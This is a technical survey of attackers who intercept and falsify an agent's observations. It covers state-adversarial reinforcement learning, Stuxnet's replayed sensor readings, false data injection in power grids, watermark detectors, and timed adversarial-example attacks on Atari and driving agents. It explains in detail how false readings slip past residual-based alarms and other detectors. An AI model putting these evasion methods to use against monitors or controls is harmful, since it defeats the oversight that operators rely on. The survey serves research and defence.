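# Attackers Between an Agent and Its Environment: Intercepting and Altering What the Agent Observes

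## What it means to sit between an environment and an agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act in steps. It receives a description of its surroundings, picks an action, and then receives a new description that depends partly on that action. Developers have applied the method to games, robots, driving and energy management. Every such agent receives its descriptions through a channel, such as a camera and its cable, a network link, or software that passes along sensor readings. An attacker who takes over that channel can send the agent false descriptions, and the agent will then choose actions that suit those descriptions instead of its real situation.

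An interceptor is an attacker who controls the channel between the environment and the agent, and can both read and replace what passes through it. Computer security has an older term for this position, the man in the middle, which some work on reinforcement learning also uses. In *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024) give man-in-the-middle attacks as one realistic way for false observations to reach an agent. The term also appears in the title of *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

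### The loop without an attacker

In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) reduce learning to reach a goal to three signals between an agent and its environment: states, actions and rewards. At each step the agent receives the current state, chooses an action and sends it to the environment. One step later the environment returns a reward, which is a single number, and a new state.

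A Markov decision process (MDP) defines this loop by specifying the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what comes next.

A policy is the agent's rule for turning a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish, such as a game or a trip through a maze. Many set-ups discount later rewards, making the return R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return.

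Sutton and Barto draw the agent's boundary at the limit of what it fully controls, so they count a robot's sensors and motors as part of the environment. In their diagram, an arrow carries the state to the agent. In a real system, that arrow stands for hardware and software, which is where the interceptor sits.

### One step with the interceptor in place

With an interceptor on the channel, a single step runs as follows.

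1. The environment is in its true state, *s*. The interceptor reads *s* before the agent receives anything.
2. The interceptor applies its injection rule, a test that decides whether to attack at this step.
3. If the answer is no, the delivered observation *o* is the true state, *o* = *s*. If the answer is yes, the interceptor injects a false state, *o* = *s~*.
4. The agent feeds *o* into its policy (now the victim policy) and takes the action *a* that comes out.
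5. The environment produces a reward and a next state from the true *s* and the action *a*. The interceptor reads the new state, and the step repeats.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, write the design down in nearly this form. The standard model behind it, the state-adversarial MDP, comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The line that matters most in their definition is that the environment "still transits from the true state". A false state never enters the physics. If the agent would have taken the same action on the true state, the step goes exactly as it would have gone with no attacker present, so the interceptor can only do harm by getting the agent to choose badly. (An agent with a memory is a slight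 complication, since a false observation that changes nothing now may still sway a later choice.)

In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, an adversary reports state 1 as state 2, and states 2 and 3 as state 1. The policy that is best without interference then picks the wrong action in every state and gets no reward. A policy that acts at random in the same environment loses no reward to this adversary, because its actions don't depend on what it observes. But an agent has to respond to its observations to be useful, and that response is the only thing an interceptor can exploit.

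The same paper turns this into a bound on the loss from the best possible attack. The bound depends on the largest difference between the action probabilities a policy gives for a true state and those it gives for any false state the attacker may substitute, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The loss is at most that difference times 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest reward. At γ = 0.9 the factor 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] is 182, but the discounted return cannot change by more than 20 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only for policies whose action probabilities shift by less than about 0.11.

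From the environment's side, the interceptor and the victim together look like one agent with a different and worse policy, as *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. From the agent's side, the interceptor resembles a faulty sensor, except that it can time its errors to do the most harm. The partially observable MDP, a well-known model for agents with imperfect sensors, does not fit this case because it assumes fixed probabilities for what the agent observes in each state. Here those probabilities depend on the adversary's policy, as *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) notes.

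### Limits on the interceptor

Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker who can replace any state with any other may make the problem trivial. Most work therefore limits how far *s~* may lie from *s*, using a perturbation bound written ε. Luu and colleagues use the most common version, in which no single number in the observation may change by more than ε. The bound varies by task. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, let each of the four readings in a simulated pole-balancing task change by up to 0.05, and in a grid world they allow a report that is off by one cell. For camera images, Sun and colleagues show an attack with a bound of 15/255, or 15 brightness levels out of 255.

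The usual reason for the bound is stealth, since small changes are thought to be harder to notice. But the bound is a modelling choice, and it doesn't have to be a simple distance. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a set of feasible manipulations, which excludes those that are physically impossible or too likely to expose the attacker. The set can depend on what has already happened within the step.

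A step budget limits how many steps of an episode the interceptor may attack. Some models have no such limit. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024), for example, assumes an adversary who can perturb every step. With no budget and no risk of detection, the injection rule hardly matters, because the interceptor would let a true state pass only when no permitted false state would do more damage. When a budget limits injections, the interceptor has to weigh attacking now against attacking later, so its task is itself a decision problem.

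### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot stands in cell 2 of a corridor with five cells, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right. A charging dock is in cell 3, and stairs lead down from cell 0. The robot's policy is to move one cell right if the observation is below 3, move one cell left if it is above 3, and stop if it is 3. If nobody alters its observations, the robot reads 2, moves right and docks.

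Suppose the interceptor may misreport the position by one cell. When the robot is in cell 2, the interceptor can report 1, 2 or 3. Reports of 1 and 2 both send the robot right, toward its charger. A report of 3 makes it stop one cell short of the charger, and the interceptor can keep it there indefinitely by repeating that report. But no permitted report will move the robot left, because that requires a report of 4.

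Now suppose the interceptor can misreport the robot's position by up to three cells. When the robot is in cell 2, the interceptor reports cell 4, and the robot moves left into cell 1. The interceptor reports cell 4 again, which is three cells from the truth, and the robot moves left into cell 0 and goes down the stairs. Both moves would have been correct in cell 4. The injection rule is to report *s~* = 4 whenever the true cell is 1 or 2. A bound of two cells would still have allowed the first false report, but once the robot was in cell 1, the interceptor could have reported nothing higher than cell 3, and the robot would have stalled.

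The number of injections the attacker can make also matters. Two are enough to send the robot to the stairs, but they have to come at the first two steps, because a true report at the start lets the robot dock. With only one injection, the robot backs into cell 1, reads its true position at the next step and walks to the dock, arriving after three moves instead of one.

This robot has no memory. A robot that remembered moving left from cell 4 would expect to be in cell 3, so a second report of 4 would look wrong to it. A false observation is history-consistent if it could plausibly follow from what the agent has already seen and done. Here the history-consistent second report is 3, which only stops the robot in cell 1. An interceptor limited to history-consistent reports therefore cannot get the robot down the stairs.

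Venkatesh and colleagues tested a similar setup on a five-by-five grid. Reaching a gold cell earns 10 points and hitting a bomb loses 10, and either ends the episode. Every other move loses 1 point. Their attackers can report the agent's true cell or one next to it. An agent trained with ordinary Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action in each state, averaged a return of 7.35 with no attacker and about −612 against attackers trained to beat that kind of agent. Since the bomb subtracts only 10 points, most of that loss must come from episodes in which the agent wandered or stalled, losing 1 point per move, up to the limit of 1,000 steps. This scoring makes stalling far worse than hitting the bomb, but the owner of the corridor robot would probably rank them the other way round, which is a reason to be careful about using average return to measure harm.

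### What the interceptor knows, and whether the agent is still learning

A white-box attack uses knowledge of the victim policy's internal parameters, and a black-box attack does not. Sun and colleagues assume the attacker has a clean copy of the environment and knows the victim's policy, every defence in use, and the true state in real time, which is nearly the most access an attacker could have. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) assumes far less. Its attacker starts with only recordings of the task done safely, possibly by another controller. It has no access to the victim's parameters and sends the victim no test queries, so it computes each false observation using its own substitute models.

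A black-box attacker still reads the observation at every control step and delivers an altered one. "Black-box" describes only what the attacker knows about the policy. Gaining access to the channel is a separate practical problem. In the corridor, a black-box attacker would have to find out that a report of 4 sends the robot left, perhaps by watching the robot for a while. It would need the same control over the position signal even if it already knew the policy.

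Attacks also differ in whether they happen during or after training. Most of the work described so far concerns a trained agent whose policy no longer changes. The attack leaves that policy intact, so if the injections stop while the robot is in cell 1, it reads 1 and heads for the dock. An agent that is still learning revises its policy using whatever it receives, so the effects can persist after the attack ends. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies attackers who tamper with rewards and actions during training to make the agent learn a policy of the attacker's choosing. When rewards have to stay within bounds, tampering with rewards alone cannot achieve this in some environments, and tampering with actions alone cannot in others. The paper gives an attack that succeeds by combining them.

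### Other places to attack the loop

McMahan and colleagues divide each step into four moments: the environment enters a state, the agent receives an observation, the environment receives an action, and the agent receives a reward. An attacker might tamper at any of these moments, but the interceptor tampers only with the observation.

An attacker who alters actions lets the robot read cell 2 and choose to move right, both correctly, then sends "left" to the wheels. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives a driving example, in which a car picks a steering angle and the wheels receive a slightly different one. An attacker who changes the environment might push the robot into cell 1 or move the dock, and the robot's observations would still be true. Schott and colleagues stress that such a change affects everything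 that follows, while a false observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision. Altering rewards matters only while an agent is learning, so it does not affect the trained robot, which no longer uses them.

Papers in this literature use the word "state" inconsistently when naming attacks. Sun and Zheng's "state perturbation attack" changes the observation and leaves the state alone, while McMahan and colleagues' "state attack" moves the environment into another state. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group false observations and a manipulated environment together under attacks on the "state space". An attacker has changed the environment itself if its next transition starts from the altered state, but has changed only what the agent was shown if that transition starts from the original state.

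## Falsified sensor signals in industrial control before 2017

Control engineers studied interceptors for most of a decade before researchers applied the idea to learned agents. In a factory or power plant, the agent is a controller, a program that reads sensors and sets valves, heaters or motors. Engineers usually derive its rule from equations instead of training it, but it depends on incoming signals just as a learned agent does. *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry, 2008) proposed a mathematical framework for attacks on such systems. Someone had already built such an attack by then, but nobody had recognized it yet.

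### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is malicious software that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran, where thousands of gas centrifuges ran in groups of 164 called cascades. Antivirus researchers discovered it in 2010. An early version, which reached a malware-scanning service in 2007, closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, while a later version changed the speed of their rotors.

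Only the early version of Stuxnet replayed recorded sensor readings. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how its code ran on the industrial controllers themselves, between the electrical signals and the legitimate control program. Most of the time it passed the signals through unchanged. When an attack began, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and played them in a loop to the legitimate program, which passed them on to the operators' screens. The program kept running on these old values, but its commands no longer had any effect.

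Stuxnet therefore controlled more than the channel from environment to agent. It moved the valves itself and used false readings to keep the program and the operators from reacting. One part of the attack worked purely through false observations. Each stage of a cascade had an exhaust valve with its own small controller, which opened the valve when the pressure passed a set limit. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet changed the calibration of these controllers so that they interpreted any sensor signal as normal pressure. They would then have followed their rule correctly and kept the valves shut while the pressure rose.

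*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, reconstructs from the code how Stuxnet decided when to inject false readings. Stuxnet first waited for the plant to settle, which could take about 30 days. Among other conditions, at least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297, and most of the pressure readings had to be in their expected range. It then took 21 snapshots of the readings, one second apart, started replaying them and closed most of the centrifuge valves. It waited until the pressure near the feed point passed five times its expected value or a time limit of up to about two hours ran out, kept replaying the snapshots for roughly ten more minutes, and went back to waiting. The long initial wait makes sense because replayed readings are convincing only if the plant would have looked the same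 without the attack.

Stuxnet's speed attack took the centrifuge rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. It suspended the legitimate program while it did this, so any screen showing rotor speed would have kept the last value from before the attack. The frozen value looked right because the speed never normally changes. The 21-second replay belonged to Stuxnet's other attack, but many accounts attach it to this one. *Dynamic Watermarking*, a 2016 paper on defending control systems, has Stuxnet replaying the 21 seconds while the centrifuges spun too fast. Langner, who analysed both versions of Stuxnet, calls this the most common technical misconception about it.

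To get this position, the attackers had to get their code onto controllers in a plant that was probably cut off from the internet. The early version spread only through infected project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program the controllers. Langner argues that contractors carried the infection in on laptops and USB sticks, because they had legitimate access and much weaker security than the plant. Once the code was in place, it could fake a sensor value with one write to the controller's memory, but knowing which values to fake was much harder. The code compared the labels on valves and sensors with the layout at Natanz before acting, and Langner infers that its makers tested it on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas.

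The extent of the damage from the valve attack is unknown. McDonald and colleagues take the later change of method as a sign that the attack did not fully achieve its makers' goals. Langner thinks its makers wanted to wear the rotors out gradually and avoid a spectacular failure that engineers would investigate.

### Replay: no model needed

In 2009, before anyone had identified Stuxnet, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analysed replay attacks as a problem in control theory. The summary of Sinopoli's talk on this work, *Secure Control Against replay Attacks*, compares the attacker to intruders who record a security video and play it back during a break-in. The attacker doesn't need to know how the system behaves, only that everyone expects it to stay in a steady state.

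The system they studied already had an alarm. Its model is

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k)
y(k) = C·x(k) + v(k)

where x is the true state, u the controller's command, y the sensor reading, and w and v random noise. A Kalman filter, a standard method of estimation, uses past readings and commands to predict the next reading. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the residual. A chi-squared detector adds up recent squared residuals, scaled by their normal size, and raises an alarm when the total is too high.

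Replayed readings clash with the filter's predictions at first, but the filter corrects itself with every reading it receives, so it starts to follow the recording. The gap between its current predictions and those it made when the readings were new is multiplied at each step by a fixed matrix 𝒜, which depends on the plant, the controller and the filter. If 𝒜 is stable, the gap shrinks to zero and the residuals approach the ordinary ones from the time of the recording. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) states that the detector is therefore useless against replay when 𝒜 is stable. If 𝒜 is unstable, the gap grows without limit and a long replay sets off the alarm.

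### False data: a model of how the readings fit together

A replay attack can only show the controller past readings. An attacker who wants operators to believe in a particular false state has to construct readings for it. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) shows how to do this for a power grid.

A power grid's control centre estimates the grid's state from many meter readings. In a simplified linear model, the readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the unknown state (usually a list of voltage angles), e is measurement error, and the matrix H follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The centre computes the best-fitting estimate x̂ and checks the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖. If this exceeds a threshold τ, some readings must be bad.

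Now suppose an attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, where c is any error the attacker would like to see in the estimate. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

exactly what it was before. The false readings pass whenever the true ones would have passed.

Suppose, for example, that a grid has two unknown angles, x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, and three lines that carry flows of x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂, so the meters read 5, 3 and 2. If the attacker changes the first reading to 6, no pair of angles fits all three readings. If the attacker also changes the third to 3, the readings fit angles of 6 and 3. The attacker could add 100 instead of 1 to both readings and they would still pass the grid's check. The check limits only how much the readings disagree with each other at a single moment, so it is not a perturbation bound.

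Liu and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled ten of the 1,122 meters in a standard test grid could, in most cases, put a chosen error into one chosen state variable. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) acknowledge several obstacles. The attacker has to know the current layout of the grid, which changes often with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only inside control centres. Many of the meters are in protected substations. Experienced operators might notice something wrong, and the linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids.

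The grid estimate also describes a single moment and does not predict the next. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, studied the problem in a running control loop with a Kalman filter, where each false reading has to pass a detector that takes earlier readings into account.

### Spoofing: a model of how the system behaves over time

An attacker who knows the plant's full dynamics can simulate it under normal conditions, add noise of the right size, and send the controller the simulated readings while doing something else to the real plant. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* calls this a statistical-duplicate attack. If the false readings have exactly the probability distribution that true ones would have, given everything the controller knows, no test the controller runs on them can do better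 than guessing. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues) also shows that passive detection can fail against an attacker who has a model and access to some of the channels.

An attacker can also hide a malicious command by subtracting its effect from the sensor readings. For example, if an extra command will raise the water in a tank by 2 cm, the attacker subtracts 2 cm from the level reading, and the controller receives the reading it would have received without the command. In a linear system, this hides the effect completely if the attacker's model of the response is exact, but any error in the model leaves a trace in the readings. Perfect knowledge is rare in practice, and later work considers attackers and controllers that both have to learn the system.

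### The watermark

Mo and Sinopoli's answer to replay was to give the controller a secret that the readings ought to reflect. It works like this.

1. The controller computes its normal command, u*(k).
2. It draws a random number Δu(k), the watermark, and sends u*(k) + Δu(k) to the plant.
3. The Kalman filter receives the full command, so its prediction includes the effect that Δu(k) should have.
4. If the next readings are true, they contain that effect, and the residual stays at its normal size.
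5. If the readings are a recording, they contain the effect of old random numbers and nothing of the current ones. The residual grows. The filter can't settle down to the recording this time, because every step brings a new random number.

In a simple example, a heater's thermometer shows the target temperature, plus one degree for each extra unit of heat sent in the previous step, plus noise with a variance of 1. The controller tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to add or remove one unit of heat. With true readings, the average squared residual is 1. In a replay, the old and new tosses agree half the time and differ by two units of heat the other half, which raises the average squared residual by 2, to 3.

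The watermark makes the temperature fluctuate, adding 1 to its variance. Halving the watermark's amplitude cuts the added variance to 0.25, but the average squared residual under replay is then only 1.5, and the defender needs about sixteen times as many readings to tell the rise from chance. Sinopoli describes the same trade-off: achieving a given detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate requires accepting either worse performance or more delay. Random changes to the valves would have mattered at a plant as sensitive to pressure as Natanz. Engineers are still trying to improve the trade-off. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) chooses the random signal by optimizing it, and *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) builds the signal from randomly delayed estimates of the system's state.

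The test works only if the attacker doesn't know the random numbers. Satchidanandan and Kumar make this secrecy central to their version in *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, where the actuator adds the random signal so that a malicious sensor never learns its values. An attacker who can't see the real commands also can't pass the test by simulating the plant, because the simulation's output, like a recording, reflects the wrong commands.

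An attacker who can read each command and has a good model of the plant can simulate the response to the watermark and pass the check. Spoofing by subtraction also passes, and it doesn't require the attacker to read the watermark. The real plant responds to the watermark, and the attacker subtracts from the readings only the effect of the command they added. This requires an accurate model and write access to both commands and readings.

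Stuxnet ran on the controller, so it had access to every command as well as every reading. The 21-second loop of readings it replayed would still have failed a watermark test. But Stuxnet might also have been able to turn off the test, so a defender would want to run it on a separate machine.

### What the attacker can read, alter and know

By 2012 the literature had enough of these attacks to need a common description. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, place each attacker on three axes: what it can read during the attack (disclosure resources), what it can alter (disruption resources), and what it knows about the system beforehand. An attack policy is then a function

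a(k) = g(𝒦, I(k)),

where 𝒦 is the prior knowledge, I(k) is everything the attacker has read up to step k, and a(k) is what it changes at that step. The injection rule is part of g. An attack counts as stealthy if the residual never reaches the alarm threshold, and as successful if it drives the true state out of a safe region.

| Attack | Reads | Alters | Knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The signals it will replay, before the deception starts | The same signals | Nothing about the model, only that the system is steady |
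| False data in a grid estimate | Nothing, if it can add a fixed amount to a meter's report | A few well-chosen meters | The grid's current layout and line properties |
| Model-based spoofing | Sensor readings and commands | All sensor readings, and the commands to do damage | The full dynamics |

Replay does no damage by itself in this scheme. It hides something else, so the attacker also needs a way to disturb the plant.

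Teixeira and colleagues tested several attacks on a laboratory system of four connected water tanks, whose controller and alarm ran on a remote computer connected over a wireless network. In the replay test, the attacker stole water from one of the upper tanks. To hide the theft, it began replaying old values from one level sensor at about 90 seconds, ten seconds before opening a tap to drain the tank. It closed the tap at 180 seconds, when the tank was empty, but had to keep the replay going until about 280 seconds, when the water levels had recovered. The alarm never went off.

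This attacker controlled only one of the sensors and made up for its limited access by knowing how the tanks were connected. It could have stolen water anywhere if it had controlled every sensor, but with one it had to take water only where the loss would show up on the sensor it was falsifying. Similarly, an attacker on the test grid would need to know H to choose which ten meters to falsify and what to add to their readings.

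An attacker can also avoid detection without read access. In another test, the attacker read nothing and added a slowly growing error to one pump command and one level reading. The error followed a(k+1) = 0.95·a(k) + 0.05·a∞, where a∞ is its final value, and reached half that value after about 14 steps. The attacker had calculated a∞ in advance from how the controlled system and its alarm respond to a constant error, which takes less knowledge than the full dynamics. One tank overflowed after about two and a half minutes, again without an alarm. However, part of the alarm threshold was chosen for illustration. A stricter threshold would have forced the attacker to use a smaller error, but it would also have given the operator more false alarms.

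## From altering every frame to choosing a few, 2017 onwards

The attackers in the water-tank tests calculated their false readings from equations for the plant. An agent that plays a video game from its screen has no comparable equations for an attacker to study, but it does have a neural network. Researchers had shown in 2013 that small, calculated changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. An image changed in this way is called an adversarial example. In early 2017 two groups tried adversarial examples on game-playing agents. These agents observe the game as pictures of the screen, called frames, and the first attackers altered every frame.

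### Every frame: the fast gradient sign method

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked fully trained agents on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They made their false frames with the fast gradient sign method, which came from earlier work on image classifiers. The false frame is *s~* = *s* + η, with

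η = ε · sign(∇ₛ J(θ, s, y)).

Here ε is the perturbation bound, θ is the network's parameters, and y is the policy's output, a probability for each action. The loss J is minus the logarithm of the probability of the most likely action, so raising J makes that action less likely. The gradient ∇ₛJ shows, for each pixel, whether J rises or falls as the pixel gets brighter. The interceptor brightens a pixel by ε if brightening raises J and darkens it by ε if brightening lowers J.

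A linear function shows why a tiny ε can be enough. If the output is a weighted sum of the pixels, the method pushes every term in the same direction and the effects add up. The agents took in four frames of 84 × 84 pixels at a time, or 28,224 numbers. With ε = 0.001 and weights of equal size, the output moves by about 28 times one weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by 0.17 times one weight. Real networks are not linear, but Huang and colleagues note that they often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions.

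*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared random noise with the fast gradient sign method on an agent that played Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, did little harm, and noise of up to 0.05 did severe harm. The fast gradient sign method worked with changes of 0.001.

At the same bound of 0.001, Huang and colleagues often cut an agent's score by half or more, with each of the three training algorithms they tested. No viewer could notice a change that small. But an interceptor on a cable carrying ordinary 8-bit images couldn't deliver it, because those images store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, and rounding would remove the change. The interceptor would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software, after the software had converted the image.

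Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change to a frame instead of the change to each pixel. The best attack then altered a few pixels by large amounts. In one Pong frame, it drew a fake ball below the real one. For the same ε, attacks under this limit did the most damage.

### Attacking an agent while it learns

A month earlier, Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, had attacked an agent that was still learning to play Pong. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates a Q-value for each action: the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Training moves the estimate for the latest action toward the target

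r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′, and Q̂ is a copy of the network that the training program refreshes at intervals. Since s′ appears in the target, a false s′ makes the agent learn the wrong value.

The attack has a preparation stage and a cycle that repeats at every step.

1. Before the victim starts training, the attacker trains an agent on a reward of its own choosing. This gives the policy that it wants the victim to learn.
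2. The attacker also creates a replica of the victim's network, with random parameters.
3. At each step, the attacker reads the new state and looks up the action that its own policy would take there.
4. It uses the replica to calculate a small change that makes this action look best.
5. It trains the replica on the altered state and then releases that state to the victim.

The attacker does not know the victim's parameters, so it relies on the victim being fooled by the same false states that fool the replica. It must change each state before the victim receives it, and Behzadan and Munir suggest either acting faster than the victim samples its environment or delaying the signal. Their Pong game produced eight observations per second, which leaves at most an eighth of a second to change each one. According to the review *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), the attack produced a policy that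 always lost, in almost as many training steps as an undisturbed agent needs to reach its best performance. Ordinary training took this agent about 16 hours to win slightly more than half its games, so the attacker would have to control the channel for a long time.

*Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) describes an attacker who follows the simplest kind of injection rule, altering each observation with a fixed probability regardless of the state of the game.

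### Striking when a reward is near

In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) write the injection rule as a function that returns true or false for each observation. Which quantity the function should compute remains an open question.

Kos and Song used the estimated value of the state to choose which frames to alter. A3C, the algorithm that trained their Pong agent, learns an estimate V(*s*) of the future return from state *s* alongside the policy. Their interceptor computed V on the true frame and injected a perturbation only if V was above 1.4. They wanted to disturb the agent just when it was close to earning a reward.

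They compared this rule with a blind schedule that injected at every tenth frame. The value rule did a great deal of damage with about 120 injections per game, while the blind schedule did little with about 125. Since the counts were nearly equal, the difference came from the timing of the injections.

Another of their schedules calculated a new change at every tenth frame and added the same change to the nine frames that followed. This worked as well as calculating a new change for every frame. The interceptor does a tenth of the computing but still alters every frame.

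A high value means that a reward is likely, but not necessarily that the next action matters. Just after the agent hits a winning shot in Pong, V should be high, but the paddle can no longer affect the point. V may well be lower when the ball is heading for the agent's side and a miss would lose the point. Kos and Song tested the rule on only one game, so their result is better evidence for timing attacks in general than for this particular threshold.

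### Striking when one action stands out

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, stated the timing problem in full. In an episode of L steps, the interceptor must choose when to inject, and a false state for each injection, so that the agent's expected return is as low as possible with at most Γ injections. There are 2^L ways to choose the steps alone, or about 10³⁰ for an episode of 100 steps, and each choice changes the states that follow. Lin and colleagues therefore used a rule of thumb instead, which they call the strategically timed attack.

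Their rule looks at the difference between the highest and lowest probability that the policy gives to any action:

c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a).

The interceptor injects if c(s) is at least a threshold β. Suppose a policy chooses between three actions with probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The gap c(s) is 0.01, so the policy is choosing almost at random, presumably because the choice makes little difference. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the gap is 0.86. If β is 0.5, the interceptor injects in the second state but not the first. In Pong, the gap is small while the ball is far from the paddle and large when the ball is about to reach it.

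After picking a step, the interceptor looks for a false frame that makes the agent's least likely action the most likely. Lin and colleagues used a method that is slower than the fast gradient sign method and searches for the smallest sufficient change. They allowed changes of up to about 0.007 per pixel. By varying β, they measured the agent's score at different attack rates. Averaged over five Atari games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command), attacking about 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking every step. They attacked less often to avoid detection, assuming that rare injections are harder to notice.

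β is hard to carry over from one agent to another because the gap can depend on the scale of the rewards. A DQN produces Q-values instead of probabilities, so Lin and colleagues converted them with the softmax function, which makes each action's share proportional to e raised to its Q-value. Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 then give a gap of 0.07. If the designers had multiplied every reward by ten, the same agent would have Q-values of 20, 19 and 18 and a gap of 0.58.

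Duplicate actions also distort the gap. Kos and Song point out that Pong has six actions but only three distinct effects: up, down and nothing. A policy that puts 0.45 on each of two "up" actions and 0.025 on each of the other four moves up with probability 0.9, but the gap between its highest and lowest action probabilities is only 0.425.

### Why a strong preference need not mean a costly mistake

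A more serious weakness is that the gap measures how lopsided the policy's probabilities are, and training can make them lopsided even when the actions differ little in value. Suppose one action has an expected return of 10.0 and the only alternative has 9.9. Training keeps shifting probability toward the better action and may end at 0.95 to 0.05. The gap is then 0.90, but forcing the worse action lowers the expected return by only 0.1. In another state, two actions are worth 10 each and a third is worth −10, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The gap is only 0.35, yet forcing the third action lowers the expected return by 20. With β at 0.5, the interceptor would make an injection in the first state but not in the second.

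Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Lin's rule tended to trigger attacks while the car was driving straight, where the agent earns more reward and its policy therefore strongly favours one steering action. The car can recover from a wrong turn on a straight stretch, but it is less stable near a corner, where a single bad action can cause a crash. Lin's rule needed about 80 injections in a 400-step episode to do as much damage as one well-placed injection.

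### Predicting the damage first

Lin and colleagues had already used prediction for a different purpose, to lure an agent into a state of the attacker's choosing. For their "enchanting attack", they trained a model to predict future frames, sampled 2,000 sequences of actions, refined the best of them, and picked the one predicted to end nearest the target. The interceptor then sent a false frame to induce the first action, and planned again from wherever the agent ended up. In three of the five games, the attack reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. The attack also requires a false frame at every step.

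In Sun and colleagues' critical-point attack, the interceptor uses prediction to decide when to inject. It first trains a model on recorded play to predict the next state from the current state and action. Then, at each step, it does the following:

1. It predicts where the environment will be M steps later if it does nothing.
2. It makes the same prediction for each sequence of actions that it could force on the agent over the next N steps, with the agent acting normally after that.
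3. It scores each predicted outcome with a damage measure and compares the score with that of the undisturbed outcome.
4. If the difference is above a threshold, it injects false states to force that sequence. Otherwise it lets the true state pass and repeats the process at the next step.

For the racing car, the damage measure was distance from the centre of the track. The interceptor considered 200 steering angles for a single step (N = 1) and looked three steps ahead (M = 3), because a bad turn of the wheel takes a moment to take effect. In 81.5% of cases, it correctly predicted whether an attack would cause a crash.

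This attack requires a lot of preparation. The attacker has to choose a damage measure for each task. Sun and colleagues tried using the agent's reward instead, but their reward predictions became inaccurate over longer horizons. They trained the prediction models on about 20 million frames. For the Atari games, the models used the console's memory instead of the screen, and an attacker who intercepts only the video signal would not have access to that memory.

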